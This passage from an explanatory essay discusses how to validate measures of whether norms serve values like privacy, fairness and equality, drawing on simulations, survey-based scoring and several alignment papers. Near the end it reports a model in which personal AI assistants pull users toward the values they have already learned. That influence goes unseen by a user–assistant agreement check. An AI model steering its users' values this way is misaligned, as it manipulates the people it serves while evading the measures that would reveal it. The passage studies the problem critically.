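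This separation shows what people are disagreeing about. A member who says the scorer overlooks nicknames is criticizing the instrument, while one who says privacy should include freedom from being watched is criticizing the definition. Better software can resolve only the first complaint. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really about what fairness is, and that people should openly treat them as disputes about values. The two communities that used the mutual-aid app had this kind of disagreement.

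Jacobs and Wallach also show how easily a convenient measure can replace the concept it is meant to capture. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests also depend on where the police patrol. Complaints to the moderator would be a similarly poor measure of privacy, because people can't complain about gossip they never hear about.

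An evaluator can look for several kinds of evidence that the forum's score measures privacy:

- The checklist covers the main ways of harming privacy, including hints and screenshots.
- States that score badly are also ones that residents, asked separately, describe as intrusive.
- The score stays the same when posts become ruder without revealing anything more.
- Using the score to choose rules doesn't encourage moderators to hide leaks.

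Collecting such evidence takes work. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire about whether an AI system seems to share its user's values by having experts filter questions from earlier studies, then testing them on 607 users. The final 13 questions measure whether the system seems to understand the user's values and whether it seems to act on them. Answers from a second group of 259 people confirmed this two-part structure. The questionnaire measures what users perceive, so it wouldn't show that a system serves their values. A questionnaire about privacy on the forum would have the same limit, since residents may not know what others have read about them.

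*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that validity problems compound when an automated evaluation has several stages. Suppose that, across many rules, simulated exposures correlate at 0.8 with real exposures, and real exposures correlate at 0.7 with the harm to privacy. If the errors at the two stages are unrelated, simulated exposures correlate at only 0.56 with the harm, even though each stage might look acceptable on its own.

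The log of violations needs its own check, because a scorer that judges privacy well isn't necessarily good at recognizing violations of the norm. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) warns against treating tests of what a model values as tests of whether it can apply a norm. A model might give privacy great weight and still misjudge whether "the nurse with the red door" counts as naming someone.

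### Searching for high scores

Searching for the norms that maximize a flawed score makes its flaws more damaging, because the search can exploit them just as it can exploit a simulator's mistakes. For example, the taxes that scored best for equality made most evaders rich.

The tax society's best norms for fairness are more troubling, because they scored 0.93 indirectly. Fairness was supposed to mean punishing evaders, but the fine and the chance of being caught were about the same as under the best norms for equality. Instead, these norms heavily taxed the two richest groups, where undetected evaders usually ended up, at 72% and 66%, and sent much of the money to the middle groups. The poorest fifth received only 2% of the fund, so anyone who fell into that group stayed there.

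The poorest fifth has 40 members, and the whole society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding people were stuck in poverty with them. Their poverty does not affect the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders are. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the search did not account for the harm to people who paid their taxes. Adding equality to the goal raised the fines, which affect only evaders, but lowered the fairness score to 0.88.

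On the forum, a search for maximum privacy might give the highest score to a queue so slow that everybody stops posting. The open-discussion score would reveal this problem, but not a rule that drives gossip to a private chat outside the simulated state. It would help to read some of the simulated paths under the winning rule, score them with a measure that the search didn't use, and ask how the rule achieves its result. If it does so in a way that has nothing to do with why people value privacy, the high score is a reason to doubt that the rule serves privacy.

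### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The alignment degree assumes that a norm serves a value through its consequences. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, propose an alternative that needs no paths or simulator. They start from how a value judges the action that a norm regulates. For each value, a judgement function gives the action two numbers from -1 to 1. The first, *α*<sup>+</sup>, says how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the second, *α*<sup>-</sup>, how praiseworthy it is to skip it. They can't both be positive or both be negative. A promotion function then gives the norm's degree:

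- obligation: (*α*<sup>+</sup> - *α*<sup>-</sup>)/2
- permission: *k* × (*α*<sup>+</sup> - *α*<sup>-</sup>)/2
- prohibition: (*α*<sup>-</sup> - *α*<sup>+</sup>)/2

The decision-maker chooses *k*, between 0 and 1, to say how much a permission counts compared with an obligation.

In one example, people find garbage blocking their way. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up has a degree of 0.4. For timeliness, cleaning it up scores -0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5, so the degree is -0.5. Civility matters more in this society and counts double, so the obligation's total is 2 × 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all the garbage in sight totals 0, and permission to kick the garbage aside totals -1. The method therefore selects the obligation to clean up the garbage blocking the way.

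Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. Each norm permits or prohibits either adoption by same-sex couples or justified divorce, and the values are religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of a country's respondents who consider it important, and the judgement of an action under religion is those respondents' average answer to a related question. The weight and judgements for permissiveness come from the other respondents. Permitting adoption scores 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and -0.62 in Albania. The method recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in the first two countries and prohibiting both in Albania.

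These scores are weaker evidence about values than they seem. Averaging the groups' answers, weighted by each group's share, gives the average answer of all respondents. Dividing people by their interest in religion therefore has no effect on the final score, which is an opinion poll result. The question about adoption also asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, so people were partly judging outcomes. The five possible answers are scored at equal intervals, and different spacing could change the sign of a score as close to zero as the Czech 0.07. If 30% of Czech respondents chose "disagree", scoring that answer at -0.8 instead of -0.5 would make the total negative.

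Serramia and colleagues call their approach "inherently utilitarian" and concede that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They also assume that the society's values are known and the candidate norms already listed. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar object that if degrees are added up, five mediocre norms that each contribute 0.4 through minor values would beat one norm that contributes 1.6 through the most important value. They prefer to rank norms by the importance of the values they promote, without using numbers. A ranking is enough because that method doesn't average over uncertain outcomes, but a simulation has to average and therefore needs numbers.

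In 2022, Montes and Sierra objected to earlier versions of the method, in which the designer entered how far each norm supports each value. They argued that researchers must assess this support empirically, by what the norm brings about. The 2023 method partly addresses the objection by deriving the support from judgements of actions, but the degree of support it calculates depends only on those judgements and on whether the norm is an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. A ban on publishing unreviewed posts about neighbours would get the same degree for privacy if everyone obeyed it, if nobody did, or if the moderator approved every post without reading it. Montes and Sierra have the better argument for privacy and equality, because these values depend heavily on how people respond to a rule.

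Many people think a lie is wrong even when it does no harm. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that following a norm and causing harm vary independently. For example, a strictly honest person may reveal a neighbour's secret, and someone may expose a fraud by breaking a norm of loyalty. Scoring actions detects a harmless lie, while scoring outcomes detects the damage from revealing the secret, so combining the two scores into one number would hide the conflict between them.

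Fair procedure depends on how a decision comes about. Suppose a moderator suspends Mr Hill, in one case after hearing his side and in another without asking him. The two cases may end in the same state, and would then get the same final-state score. Scores for the whole path can differ, provided the record includes the hearing. A path score can also depend on every lie and broken promise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' sum of rewards for states and actions has the right form for this.

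Path scores don't fully capture rights. Suppose a rule lets the moderator publish one member's medical history to stop a rumour that would expose five others. A score that counts exposures favours the rule, but someone who believes in a right to privacy may say that nobody should sacrifice one person's privacy to protect that of others. Scoring actions doesn't guarantee the right either if the method adds up the scores, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the violation. It is safer to first exclude norms that permit such violations and then simulate only the rest.

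A permission that nobody uses also has no effect on a path score. If a rule allows moderators to read private messages but none does on any of the 100 paths, the alignment degree is the same as it would be without the rule. Serramia and colleagues' method would give the rule a negative degree for privacy, because it permits a blameworthy action. Many people would object to such a power even before anyone used it.

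### Norms that change the values

Norms can change what people care about as well as the world around them, but so far we have treated the value as fixed. Ajmeri and colleagues use the term "tipping point" for the point at which a norm causes a lasting change in people's values, and say that researchers can't yet predict where it lies.

Suppose the forum starts publishing everyone's full name and street, and members gradually stop minding. After a year, the rule's effect on privacy would be -0.5 when judged by their old values and 0.1 when judged by their new ones. If both count equally, the effect is -0.2. It becomes positive only if the new values get more than five sixths of the weight. Even a perfectly accurate simulation can't determine this weight.

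Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show in a mathematical model how a measure of agreement can miss such a problem. Their subject is personal AI assistants rather than norms. An assistant keeps learning its user's values, but it also pulls the user back toward the values it has already learned. Meanwhile, the values that suit the surrounding society move at a steady speed *v*. In the long run, the user lags behind them by

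lag = *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it learns, and *w* is how fast the user adapts to society. The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of the user is *v*/*λ*, which doesn't depend on *α*.

With the default settings (*v* = 0.002, *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without any pull (0.04). The distance between user and assistant is 0.02 in both cases, so someone who checked only how well the assistant matches its user would miss the doubling. Similarly, members' satisfaction with a privacy rule could stay high because the rule has changed what satisfies them.

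In the model, some set of values is best suited to society at each moment, and people do better the closer their values are to it. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that these values are morally right, and they note that resisting social change can be a duty. A change in values can also be an improvement. For example, members who have used the moderation queue for a year may better understand why a false accusation hurts.

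Tomašev and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of past, present and expected future values. Choosing the weights still takes judgement. For the forum, the evaluator can write down the scoring rule before the simulation starts and apply it to every state, so that changing the members' values can't raise the norm's score. Real members can then score the same states again after living under the norm. If the scores differ, the forum should discuss which values it wants to keep before anyone averages the scores.
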